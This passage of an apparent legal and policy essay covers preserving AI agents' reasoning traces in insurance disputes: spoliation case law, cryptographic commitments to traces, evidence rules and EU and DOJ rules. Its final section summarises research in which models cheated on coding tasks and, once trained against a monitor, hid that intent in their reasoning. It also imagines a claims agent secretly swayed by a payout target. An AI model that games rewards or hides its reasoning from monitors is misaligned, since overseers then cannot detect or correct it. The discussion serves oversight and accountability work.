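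In New York, courts can sanction a party for losing evidence through ordinary negligence, but the homeowner then has to show that the evidence was relevant. If the loss was intentional or grossly negligent, courts presume relevance.

A New York judge applied these rules to a 30-day deletion policy in *Greater N.Y. Mut. Ins. Co. v SKOUT Monitoring, LLC* (Cohen, 2026). SKOUT monitored an insurer's network for signs of hacking, but criminals broke into the network in May 2021. SKOUT's analysts had discussed their work in Slack messages, which disappeared after 30 days because nobody switched off the automatic deletion. The insurer sent its demand letter on December 16, more than six months after the attack.

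SKOUT argued that its duty to preserve evidence began with that letter. Cohen decided that it began on June 2, the day after SKOUT learned of the attack, because SKOUT's own investigation had by then found that alerts had gone to the wrong client. SKOUT had also once taught the same insurer to "document everything" after an attack because memory isn't enough. Cohen found gross negligence, ordered an adverse inference and awarded the insurer its costs.

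SKOUT had exported some of its records to a spreadsheet before deleting them. The spreadsheet kept the ticket numbers, the times and the codes showing how analysts had closed each alarm, but left out the analysts' narrative notes. Cohen thought those notes might have been important in deciding whether SKOUT could have prevented the attack. An insurer that keeps "deny claim 4417, pay $0" and throws away the reasoning trace would make a similar mistake.

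Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many of the largest American corporate disputes, uses a rule worded much like the federal one but allows an adverse inference for recklessness as well as intent. Recklessness here means knowing that what you do, or fail to do, may destroy evidence.

The court applied this in May 2026 in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (Laster, 2026), a lawsuit over the sale of the wrestling company WWE. Shareholders said that Vince McMahon, its controlling owner, had steered the sale to a friend's company in return for a job and help with a federal investigation. McMahon and several executives had used the messaging app Signal. The company had told them in writing to preserve their messages and suspend any automatic deletion, but none of them checked their settings, and most set individual chats to delete messages within hours or a day.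 One executive had written "Signal" backwards in a message and testified to having "no idea" why.

The defendants argued that a few missing chats hardly mattered because the companies in the deal had produced more than 37,000 documents. Laster replied that nobody could know how many messages were missing, and that people who delete selectively probably delete the most revealing ones.

The remedy would suit a dispute about an AI agent's reasons. Laster presumed five facts, including that the promises of a job and of legal help had influenced McMahon's decisions. The defendants could still disprove them, but only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in a civil case. In the homeowner's case, a court could similarly presume that the payout target influenced the denial and require the insurer to prove otherwise. That seems fairer than deciding the whole case against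 the insurer, which may have had a valid exclusion to rely on.

The presumptions were never tested at trial, because the parties settled the day before it was due to begin, according to Bloomberg Law's *McMahon, WWE Reach Deal With Investors to End UFC Merger Suit* (2026).

### What the duty doesn't cover

All of these rules depend on a duty to preserve evidence, which normally begins only when a party expects a lawsuit or reasonably should. Before then, a company can usually delete its records in good faith. The blog New York Civil Practice (2026) quotes a March 2026 appeal decision, *Atsaves v. El Caribe Caterers*, in which the court said that a defendant with no pending lawsuit or notice of a specific claim shouldn't be sanctioned for discarding things in good faith as part of its normal business. New York's strict rules on negligence therefore don't help someone whose evidence disappeared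 before the duty began.

Judges can disagree a lot about when the duty to preserve evidence begins. Midpage's *Riptide Autonomous Solutions LLC* summarises a dispute in which the defence company BAE deleted former employees' email accounts under its retention policy. The other side argued that a November 2020 letter demanding indemnification had already put BAE on notice, but the court held that it hadn't. The lawsuit began in May 2022.

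Once the duty exists, it also covers new records. WWE told staff in its notices to keep relevant documents "created in the future". If several homeowners had already sued over the payout target, the insurer would have to keep relevant traces from later claims, even when those claimants had not yet complained.

The federal rule doesn't require anybody to create a record. Grimm (2015), in an official summary, notes that it doesn't create the duty to preserve either, which comes from older case law. An insurer that chooses a model with no visible reasoning, or sets its software not to save any, has no reasoning record that it could be penalized for losing. Zero data retention has nearly the same effect, since the text is usually gone before anyone could expect a lawsuit. A court might judge an insurer more harshly if it switched to zero data retention after the first complaints came in.

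The duty also covers information held by a vendor, but only if the party controls it. According to Subject to Inquiry, a blog by the law firm McGuireWoods, control can mean a legal right to get the information or the practical ability to do so. Some courts require the legal right. An insurer whose contract lets it export its data, or ask the vendor to pause deletion, may therefore have to do so once it expects a lawsuit.

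That works reasonably well for prompts and answers, but less well for the raw trace, because an insurer that rents its model can fairly say it doesn't control the readable text. If the insurer's software saved the encrypted copy, a court could reasonably order the insurer to keep it. The homeowner could also subpoena the developer for the trace, but a company outside the dispute usually has no duty to keep anything before a subpoena arrives.

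The control test gives insurers a bad incentive not to negotiate a right to have traces retained. An insurer that gets this right takes on a duty to use it, and can no longer say that it had no control over the trace. But using a vendor isn't a complete defence. Law360's *Allianz Affiliate Hit With Sanctions Over Data Spoliation* reports that a New York federal court sanctioned an insurer after its software vendor accidentally deleted relevant data.

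### The dispute over OpenAI's chat logs

The leading dispute over AI records is the copyright litigation that The New York Times began against OpenAI on December 27, 2023. The Times and other publishers say that OpenAI copied their articles to train its models and that ChatGPT repeats them to users. They want ChatGPT's output logs to prove the second claim, but OpenAI was deleting many of those logs under its ordinary 30-day policy.

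On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had asked it to erase and data that privacy laws might require it to erase. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* reports that OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider and that Wang refused within days. Singh's *NYT to Search Deleted ChatGPT Logs After Court Victory Over OpenAI* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein then rejected OpenAI's objections. In October the court ended the general duty to keep new logs, but OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved.

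The parties then disputed how many logs the publishers could see. The publishers asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal details removed. OpenAI later resisted handing over the full 20 million, but Wang ordered it to. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Stein upheld the order. In March 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text. Wang put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions.

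The publishers filed a much larger request on July 9. In it, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations so that nobody could search them, and of continuing to delete logs after the preservation order. They also say that it replaced millions of the logs they had requested for the sample, and that for two years it falsely told the court it had no practical way to search its data. They want the judge to:

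- bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs
- find that the full logs contained substantial copying from their articles
- bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise
- tell the jury about these findings
- make OpenAI pay their related costs

These are one side's accusations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't immediately respond to the motion and has previously denied wrongdoing in the litigation. The last step reported in *OpenAI faces discovery sanctions motion by New York Times* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) is an instruction from Wang to propose a timetable for further arguments by July 17.

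In their motion, the publishers argue that OpenAI meant to distort the evidence. To avoid depending on proof of intent, they also rely on the court's separate power to punish a party for disobeying an order, which doesn't require it. Barring OpenAI from using the sample looks like an ordinary curative measure, but finding that the missing logs contained copying is very close to an adverse inference. If the judge treats that finding as a remedy for lost data, the publishers will probably have to prove intent.

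This case offers a homeowner little reassurance. The preservation order came more than sixteen months after the first lawsuit, and the publishers count at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings before July 2026. Nobody could afford that much litigation over an $18,000 claim. The order also covered "output log data", which doesn't clearly include reasoning that users never see. And it bound a developer that was itself being sued, whereas the homeowner's claim was denied by a developer's customer.

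### From the denial to the demand letter

Suppose the insurer runs a downloadable model and so has the raw trace. On day 0 the agent denies the claim. On day 30 the insurer's software deletes the trace, as it does with every trace. The homeowner has spent those weeks drying out the ceiling and looking for a lawyer. The insurer receives its first complaint on day 45, in a demand letter from the homeowner's lawyer.

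The first question is whether the insurer should have expected a lawsuit by day 30. It will say no, because it denies claims every day and very few of those homeowners sue. If a court agrees, the insurer had no duty to preserve the trace for litigation, even though the trace was important and irreplaceable and would have cost almost nothing to keep. The letter on day 45 creates a duty to preserve whatever is left, but by then the trace has been gone for 15 days.

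The homeowner can reasonably reply that in the SKOUT and WWE cases, the duty began before any demand letter because sophisticated companies should have expected a lawsuit. But SKOUT had just found its own mistakes, and McMahon was pursuing a risky deal during a scandal. A routine denial gives an insurer less reason to expect a lawsuit, unless someone there had flagged the claim as likely to end in court.

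The insurer's own lawyers may give the homeowner a better reply. Insurers often refuse to hand over documents written after a denial, arguing that they were prepared in anticipation of litigation. If this insurer says that about a memo from day 10, the homeowner can reply that the insurer must also have been anticipating litigation when it deleted the trace on day 30. Some courts have accepted this reasoning.

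Small changes to the facts make a big difference:

| What happened by day 30 | Federal rule | New York | Delaware Chancery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The insurer had no reason to expect a lawsuit | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| A lawyer wrote on day 20 and the insurer carelessly let the deletion run | Curative measures, if the loss caused prejudice | Adverse inference possible | Adverse inference only if the insurer knew the risk |
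| A lawyer wrote on day 20 and a manager let the deletion run to get rid of the trace | Adverse inference possible | Adverse inference possible | Adverse inference possible |

The homeowner could improve their position a lot by having a lawyer write to the insurer within a week of the denial, asking it to keep the agent's reasoning. Few people would think to do this, because a denial letter doesn't usually mention that the reasoning exists. So ordinary spoliation law helps people who get a good lawyer quickly, who probably needed the least help.

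### What a retention duty would change

The simplest way to help the homeowner is to require the insurer to keep the trace whether or not it expects a lawsuit. With a 30-month retention period, the trace would still exist on day 45, when the demand letter would add the ordinary duty to preserve it. If the trace disappeared on day 60, the insurer would have breached both duties and could hardly blame routine deletion, so a court could much more easily infer intent.

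Some existing record-keeping rules may already apply to reasoning traces. California, for example, requires insurers to keep the notes and work papers for each claim, in enough detail to reconstruct what happened, for the current year and the previous four. Lawmakers wrote such rules with human claims handlers in mind, but a regulator could reasonably treat an agent's reasoning as notes on the claim. This argument is stronger when the insurer has the trace than when only the developer does.

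However, breaking a retention law doesn't automatically lead to a penalty in the homeowner's lawsuit. Suppose the insurer illegally deletes the trace on day 30. According to the committee note to Rule 37(e), a duty to keep records under another law doesn't necessarily mean that the party had a duty to keep them for the lawsuit. A federal judge could therefore agree that the insurer broke the retention law but refuse any sanction under the rule, leaving only whatever fine the regulator can impose.

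Courts have sometimes been more generous. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), a school had rejected a teacher for a job and destroyed records of how it chose among the candidates, although a regulation required it to keep them. A federal appeals court held that breaking such a regulation can support an inference against the employer when the regulation exists to protect people like the teacher. But the case came before the 2015 rule, which requires intent before a court can draw that inference from the loss of electronic records.

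A legislature that wants the duty to work in court should therefore write the consequence of losing a trace into the law. It could require courts to presume, when an insurer can't produce a trace it had to keep, that any payout target in the agent's instructions influenced the denial, unless the insurer proves otherwise. An exception for traces lost in floods or in other ways the insurer couldn't reasonably have prevented would make this fairer. A real drawback is that the presumption would punish some honest but careless insurers, though they would have had 30 months' notice of what to keep.

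The insurer can also promise in the policy to keep the trace. Deleting it would then be a breach of contract, but the homeowner would struggle to prove what the trace was worth when nobody can read it. The policy should therefore state what happens if the trace is missing, and since homeowners don't negotiate their policies, a regulator would probably have to require the term. If the insurer rents its model, it would help to have a separate contract requiring the developer to keep traces and produce them at the insurer's request, because the traces would then be within the insurer's control.

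Any of these duties is easier to enforce if the homeowner can show that a trace existed. The boy in 1722 still had the empty setting, but a homeowner with only a denial letter has no comparable evidence unless the insurer has published a commitment to the trace.

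## What a court or regulator may infer when a commitment is not opened

Suppose the insurer did print a commitment on the denial letter, and eight months later the homeowner's lawyer asks for the trace. The insurer may open the commitment, offer a text that doesn't match it, or open nothing. An insurer that never made a commitment has nothing to open. A court should draw a different conclusion in each case:

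| Outcome | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment opens | The text existed by the published date and hasn't changed | Whether the text is complete, true or faithful |
| The text doesn't match | The insurer's copy differs from what it committed to | How much it differs, and why |
| Nobody opens the commitment | Some record existed by that date | What it contained, when it disappeared and why |
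| No commitment exists | Very little, unless the insurer should have made one | Whether there was ever a trace |

A mismatch can come from sloppy storage as well as from misconduct. The auditor should first try undoing the usual storage faults, such as changed line endings and trimmed spaces. If any resulting version produces the published value, the commitment has opened.

The same method can sometimes recover deleted words. If the insurer hands over an edited trace with the real nonce, anyone who can guess what is missing can check the guess against the commitment. Suppose the insurer deleted "payout target noted" from a two-page trace. An auditor could list 100 likely words, which give a million three-word phrases, and try each phrase in each of the 1,000 gaps between the remaining words. A good graphics card could test those billion guesses in under a minute, and it would find the deleted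 phrase if all three words were on the list. A careful cheat would therefore claim to have lost the nonce, so a court shouldn't treat a lost nonce as more excusable than a lost trace.

If no commitment exists, what a court may infer depends on the insurer's usual practice. An insurer that published commitments for 99.9% of its denials in March, but not for this one, should have to explain why this one is missing. If the insurer has never published any, the homeowner has to rely on ordinary spoliation law. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warn of a similar problem in government, where agencies that don't create records of their dealings with AI effectively shield their decisions from oversight.

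### What a commitment adds to spoliation law

A commitment on the denial letter makes it hard for the insurer to deny that it made some record that day, whereas without one the insurer can reply that its software never saved the agent's reasoning.

The insurer could still say that the record was trivial, because a commitment to an empty file looks just like a commitment to a two-page trace. A developer's signature on the trace would mostly settle this. A public rule about what every record must contain would too, since the insurer would then have to admit either that a trace existed or that it had broken the rule.

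The commitment also shows when the record was created, but not when it was lost. Suppose the homeowner's lawyer first writes to the insurer on day 20. If the trace disappeared on day 10, the insurer may have had no duty to keep it for a lawsuit, but if it disappeared on day 30, the insurer had that duty. The day 0 commitment would be the same in either case, so the court would need later evidence that somebody still had the text, such as an escrow company's receipt or a random audit that opened the commitment on day 25.

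The commitment mainly spares the homeowner from having to argue about whether a reasoning trace existed. It does not prove the intent that Rule 37(e) requires for the harshest penalties.

### Innocent reasons for failing to open

Even a careful insurer will sometimes fail to open a commitment, perhaps because it kept the trace but lost or corrupted the nonce. If one of the nonce's 32 bytes is wrong, a laptop can quickly try all 8,160 possible corrections. If the whole nonce is gone, nobody can recover it. The trace is then an ordinary company document, which a court can still read but somebody may have edited. A backup made before the complaint, or the developer's own copy, could help show that the trace wasn't changed.

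The insurer may also have erased the trace lawfully by destroying the key needed to read it. It would be unfair to hold the erasure against the insurer if the homeowner asked for it and understood how it would affect a lawsuit. It would also be unfair if the insurer deleted the trace on schedule, before anyone had complained.

If the insurer rents its model, the developer may have deleted the only readable copy of the trace. The insurer never read the trace, so it can't have disliked what was in it, and the loss is not evidence that the payout target swayed the agent. But the insurer chose the developer and signed a contract that let the developer delete everything after 30 days. A court might reasonably make the insurer bear some of the consequences, as long as it doesn't treat the deletion as evidence of what the trace contained.

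### The case for reading silence as bad news

In separate papers in 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that people should assume the worst about anyone who could easily prove something and doesn't. If sellers know how good their products are and can prove it, the seller with the best product will do so. Buyers then know that a silent seller's product isn't the best, which gives the seller with the second-best product a reason to prove its quality too. This continues until only the seller with the worst product has nothing to gain by speaking.

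The same argument applies to traces. Suppose five insurers face the same complaint. If they opened their traces, a judge would put the chance that the payout target influenced the agent at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. If they all stay silent, the judge assumes the average of 40%, so the first two insurers do better by opening. The average for the other three is 60%, so the third opens as well. The last two then average 70%, so the fourth opens. The judge can now correctly infer 80% from the fifth insurer's silence.

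This works only if:

- the judge knows that the insurer has a trace it can open
- the insurer knows what the trace contains
- opening it costs little
- nobody can open a false trace
- the judge is sceptical enough about silence

Without a commitment, the fifth insurer could write a harmless trace after the fact, and the judge would learn nothing from seeing it. A commitment prevents this and shows that a record once existed, but the judge still doesn't know whether the insurer can open the commitment now.

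That gap matters a lot. In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye showed that companies with bad news can hide it by staying silent if investors think they may have no news at all. Suppose half of 100 insurers have innocently lost their traces, and the other 50 are evenly divided among the five kinds of trace. The insurers with 60% and 80% traces can now hide among those with none. For the silent insurers, the average is

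(50 × 40% + 10 × 60% + 10 × 80%) / 70 = 49%

so the worst insurer gets away with 49% instead of 80%. If only 2% of traces go missing innocently, the 60% insurers do better by opening, and the judge should treat silence as about 76%. Backups and split keys are therefore worth having even if every insurer is honest about its losses, because they make the excuse of an accidental loss less believable.

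A commitment does little to meet the other conditions. Opening a trace may expose a homeowner's illness, a lawyer's advice or a developer's trade secrets, so an insurer with a harmless trace might still refuse. Letting a judge read it privately would reduce that exposure. An insurer that can't read its agent's trace also can't use the contents to decide whether to open it. And people may be too trusting. In a laboratory experiment published in 2021, the economists Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that people weren't suspicious enough of those who chose not to disclose.

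### How far a failure to open should shift the estimate

A judge who initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the target swayed the agent can update that estimate with a likelihood ratio, as the auditor did with an opened trace. Here the ratio is how often the insurer fails to open the commitment when the target swayed the agent, divided by how often it fails to when the target didn't.

Suppose, as in the earlier invented figures, that the trace treats the target as a reason in 40% of the cases where the target swayed the agent and 4% of the others. Suppose also that 2% of all traces go missing innocently, and that the insurer refuses to open half of the surviving traces that treat the target as a reason. It opens everything else. Then:

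swayed: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.40 × 0.5 = 21.6%
not swayed: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 3.96%

The ratio is about 5.5, which raises the estimate from 20% to 58%. The result depends heavily on how often traces go missing innocently:

| Traces that go missing innocently | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 71% |
| 2% | 5.5 | 58% |
| 20% | 1.7 | 29% |
| 50% | 1.2 | 23% |

The estimate never goes above 71%, the same figure it would reach if the insurer opened a trace that treated the target as a reason. A missing trace shouldn't count as stronger evidence against the insurer than the most damaging trace it could have been. A court can still treat a missing trace more harshly to deter insurers from destroying records, but it should then acknowledge that it is imposing a penalty.

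Random audits can measure how often records are lost innocently. If an insurer fails to open 2% of randomly chosen commitments, it should fail on about six of 300 disputed claims. If it fails on 60, something other than ordinary carelessness probably explains around 54 of them. The auditor should compare records of the same age, because disputed claims may involve older records, which have had longer to go missing. Regulators have good reason to publish audit results, since a homeowner can't detect this pattern from a single claim.

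### Getting the trace into evidence in the United States

Even if the commitment is opened, the homeowner still has to persuade a judge to admit the trace. In federal court, a party offering a document normally has to authenticate it by showing that it is what the party claims. Since December 2017, two provisions of Federal Rule of Evidence 902 have allowed a qualified person to do this with a written certificate, often without testifying.

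Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file and checked by "a process of digital identification", such as a hash. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) gives the example of a technician in San Diego who copies a suspect's phone, checks the copy's hash and sends the copy to a colleague in Atlanta for analysis. Before the rule, prosecutors would have had to call both to testify, but now the first technician can sign a certificate instead, unless the other side disputes the process in time.

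The homeowner's expert could similarly certify that the trace and nonce hash to the value on the denial letter. The rule covers copies and their originals, so it doesn't fit this case exactly, but the reasoning is the same. *The Reliability and Rationale of FRE 902(14)* adds that a qualified person can also certify that the hashes don't match and that the copy has been altered. An expert who certifies a mismatch for a trace should also report any storage faults they tried to undo.

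Rule 902(13) covers records made by an electronic process that "produces an accurate result", which suits the list of commitments in a transparency log. Joseph, in *Self Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, explains that the rule uses the same form of certificate as business records but doesn't require proof that the record is a business record. The phrase "accurate result" fits a trace poorly because the model's reasoning may be nonsense. The certificate should therefore state that the software recorded the text accurately, not that the reasoning is sound. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a Texas Law Review essay, examines a related rule that critics say confuses authenticity with reliability.

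Certificates don't settle hearsay objections. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. The federal definition covers only statements by a "person", so courts generally don't treat a machine's output as hearsay, but a machine's record can contain a person's statement. If the agent copied the plumber's opinion that the pipe had leaked for weeks, the insurer can't overcome a hearsay objection to that opinion just by authenticating the trace. The homeowner can more easily use the payout target as evidence, because the insurer wrote the agent's instructions and the hearsay rule generally doesn't bar using an opponent's own statements against it.

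Experts disagree about whether AI output should count as hearsay. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, Furman (2026), the judge who chairs the committee, considers the hearsay rule "likely to be inapplicable" because it exists to allow cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) presents law professor Jeffrey Bellin's proposal to extend the definition of hearsay to AI statements. Bellin points out that no evidence rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. His proposal would still let courts admit some AI statements through the existing exceptions. The homeowner would probably argue that whatever the insurer's agent wrote was the insurer's own statement.

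### The stalled federal rule on AI evidence

The committee has also drafted Rule 707, which covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. A party offering such output without an expert would have to show that it meets the reliability standard for expert testimony. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. Public comments were mixed, and in May 2026 the committee decided not to take the rule forward yet.

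The committee revised the draft rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of anything "machine-generated". The new version requires notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* says the committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed the rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's project to write rules for AI.

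The revised rule would probably affect the insurer more than the homeowner. An insurer that used the trace to prove the pipe had leaked for weeks would be offering something very like a plumber's expert opinion. The homeowner would only be using it to show that the agent wrote about a payout target. Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should also look at what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. An insurer that often can't open its commitments would find it harder to satisfy a judge on those points.

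Furman also describes a draft Rule 901(c) on evidence that may have been fabricated with generative AI. A party alleging fabrication would first need some evidence of it, and the party offering the item would then have to show that it is more likely than not authentic. A commitment would quickly answer a charge that the insurer invented the trace after the complaint, but not a charge that someone invented it on the day of the denial. The committee is keeping this draft in reserve, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfakes.

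These are federal rules, but the homeowner would probably sue in state court. Many states model their evidence rules on the federal ones, but the lawyer would have to check that state's rules.

### The EU's presumption of a defect

In some cases, European Union law already sets a specific consequence for withholding evidence. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by defective products, including software. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026.

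Under Article 9, a person seeking compensation must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The defendant must then disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also order a party to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which could be useful for a compressed reasoning trace.

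If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The claimant still has to prove the damage and normally causation, but the court presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is typical of that kind of defect. The defendant can rebut either presumption. The law firm CMS calls the presumption of a defect a departure from current law and says it may tempt manufacturers to disclose huge amounts of material.

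The directive wouldn't help with the denied insurance claim. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, but not an unpaid $18,000. The agent didn't cause the damage to the ceiling, because the leak happened before it saw the claim.

It might help if an AI agent had caused the leak. Suppose an agent that manages a house's heating turns it off during a frost, and a pipe bursts. The homeowner could ask the agent's manufacturer for the trace. If the manufacturer refused, the court would presume a defect, and a burst pipe is a fairly typical result of heating that fails in a frost. The homeowner might also be able to sue the model's developer, as the manufacturer of a defective component, and ask the developer directly for the trace.

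However, a manufacturer that has deleted the trace will argue that the trace is no longer at its disposal. Articles 9 and 10 don't directly address deleted evidence. A commitment would prove that the trace once existed, but a court would still have to decide whether deleting it counts as failing to disclose it. If courts decide that it doesn't, manufacturers could avoid the presumption by deleting traces early.

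The time limits are also longer than for a typical insurance claim. People have three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation generally expires after ten years. The 30-month retention period that suits the insurer would therefore be too short for the heating agent.

### The Justice Department's memorandum

On December 3, 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors evaluating how well companies that develop or use AI comply with the law. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what the AI did and of the human instructions, decisions, warnings and actions around the company's use of AI.

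The memorandum's suggested questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across different systems and outside companies, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation begins. It also gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine, by asking whether it was reasonable given the risks and whether the company kept other evidence. A hospital that uses zero data retention to protect patients but keeps its own log of every prompt and action would have a much better answer than a company that kept nothing.

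None of this requires anyone to keep traces, let alone commit to them. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the Justice Department memorandum's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. The department also accepts that weak controls don't necessarily prove criminal intent, and that a good compliance programme can fail to prevent misconduct.

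The guidance still matters because it covers choices that companies make before any investigation, which ordinary spoliation law mostly doesn't. A prosecutor can now ask a company why it made those choices. An insurer with commitments for every action could better explain what its agent did if it also kept the texts. But prosecutors don't bring cases over one homeowner's ceiling claim, and a log of the agent's instructions and actions might satisfy them without any reasoning trace.

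### Three possible rules for unopened commitments

A legislature or insurance regulator could let judges and juries draw whatever inference they think fair when a commitment is not opened. Under this permissive inference, they could treat a reasoning trace lost in a flood differently from one that a manager had a motive to hide. But two juries could treat the same failure differently, which makes the outcome hard to predict, and jurors may be too trusting of a party that doesn't open its commitment. Arguing about the inference could also cost more than an $18,000 claim is worth.

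A fixed penalty is much simpler. The insurer might owe the homeowner $1,000 whenever it can't open a commitment it had to keep, whatever the reason. Nobody would have to prove intent or guess what the trace contained. But an insurer with something to hide would rather pay $1,000 than $18,000, and an honest insurer whose disk failed would owe the same $1,000.

Under a rebuttable presumption, the court assumes that the payout target influenced the denial unless the insurer proves otherwise. This puts the burden on the party with the backups, the deletion logs and the best chance of running the claim again. The insurer must also have a real opportunity to rebut the presumption. Suppose the target swayed the agent in 200 of 1,000 disputed claims. If 2% of traces go missing innocently, the earlier figures imply that the insurer would fail to open about 75 commitments, and that the target swayed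 the agent in only 43 of those cases. If the insurer couldn't rebut the presumption, courts would wrongly find influence in the other 32.

The presumption should cover only the target's influence, since the insurer may still have a valid exclusion. If the trace was simply lost, the insurer should only have to show that the target more likely than not had no influence. Delaware's higher standard of clear and convincing evidence, which Laster applied to the wrestling executives' deleted messages, makes more sense if somebody destroyed the trace on purpose or handed over an altered one.

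A combination seems best for insurance claims:

| What happened | Fixed payment | Presumption about the target |
|---|---|---|
| The homeowner knowingly asked for erasure, or the trace expired on schedule before any complaint | No | No |
| The developer lost the trace despite a contract to keep it | Yes | No, but the court may consider the circumstances |
| The insurer lost the trace or the nonce, or let the developer delete the trace early | Yes | Yes |
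| The insurer's text doesn't match, and no storage fault explains it | Yes | Yes, with the higher standard if somebody altered it on purpose |
| The insurer never made a commitment that the law required | Yes | Yes |

The last row is important because a penalty only for unopened commitments would leave an insurer better off if it never made any.

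## Whether committing traces would lead models and companies to hide reasoning

A law that requires the insurer to commit to every trace can't easily make those traces informative. If opened traces cost insurers money, insurers may prefer models that write little about their reasons, and developers may train models, perhaps unintentionally, to leave out awkward reasons. The traces would then lack some of the evidence the scheme was meant to preserve.

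### How opened traces could put pressure on a model

Developers train reasoning models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes text like that in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Committing to a trace doesn't affect this process, because the software computes the commitment after the model has written the text, and no score depends on it. An insurer could therefore commit to any number of traces without making its agent more likely to hide its reasoning.

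Pressure to hide reasoning arises when someone opens traces and uses the findings to train or choose a model. A developer might run the auditor's AI reviewer during training and penalise the model for every flag. It might train its next model on traces that had passed an audit. Or the insurer might test eight models on old claims and deploy the one with the fewest flags. Each of these practices favours a model that ignores the payout target, as it should, but equally favours one that follows the target without writing about it.

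The amount of pressure varies widely. Choosing one of eight models passes on at most three bits, whereas a training run can use a separate score for each of millions of attempts. The opened traces are a fairly small worry, because an audit that opens 74 traces of 5,000 tokens each produces 370,000 tokens, which is very little training data. The AI reviewer is more dangerous, because a developer can use it to score as many new traces as it likes.

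In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that training can lead a model to hide its reasoning. Their model sometimes cheated on coding tasks. GPT-4o, a weaker model, was very good at spotting the cheating from the traces, and much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. But when training also rewarded traces for looking innocent, some of the cheating continued and became harder to detect. *The Most Forbidden Technique*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's conclusion that this kind of training may help in the short run but "can cause a model to hide its intent". OpenAI advised developers not to apply strong training pressure to the reasoning of their most advanced models.

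A few months later, Mikulik and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. TNW (2026) reports that the position paper had around forty authors, including some from OpenAI and Google. Researchers have since found that a model's reasoning can become less legible even when no one rewards that reasoning directly.

### Pressure from training on outputs

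Even if a grader never sees the reasoning, training a model to write polite denial letters that don't mention payout targets can teach it to leave those targets out of its trace too, because the same network writes both. Researchers call this spillover. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, which found that training on outputs alone can teach a model to obscure its reasoning, even on tasks it never saw in training.

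Spillover from training on outputs might already matter more than direct training on traces. In Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Ryan Greenblatt, who has read a lot of traces from both companies' models, guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is mainly due to training on outputs, because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between reasoning and output and sometimes do their thinking in the answer.

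If an older model's traces leave out some of its reasoning, a model trained on them may learn to do the same, even if its own developer has been careful. Pachocki and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can both increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace.

Training a model to write denial letters that agree with its trace could teach it to hide its reasoning. If the homeowner's letter omits a payout target that appears in the trace, the model can make the two agree by admitting to the target in the letter or by leaving it out of the trace. A developer can remove the direct incentive to change the trace by holding it fixed and training only the letter, but this training may still affect how the model writes later traces.

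Training a model on documents about monitoring can also make its reasoning less legible. This is a mild worry for a commitment scheme, because future models will probably be trained on descriptions of it.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic graded reasoning by accident

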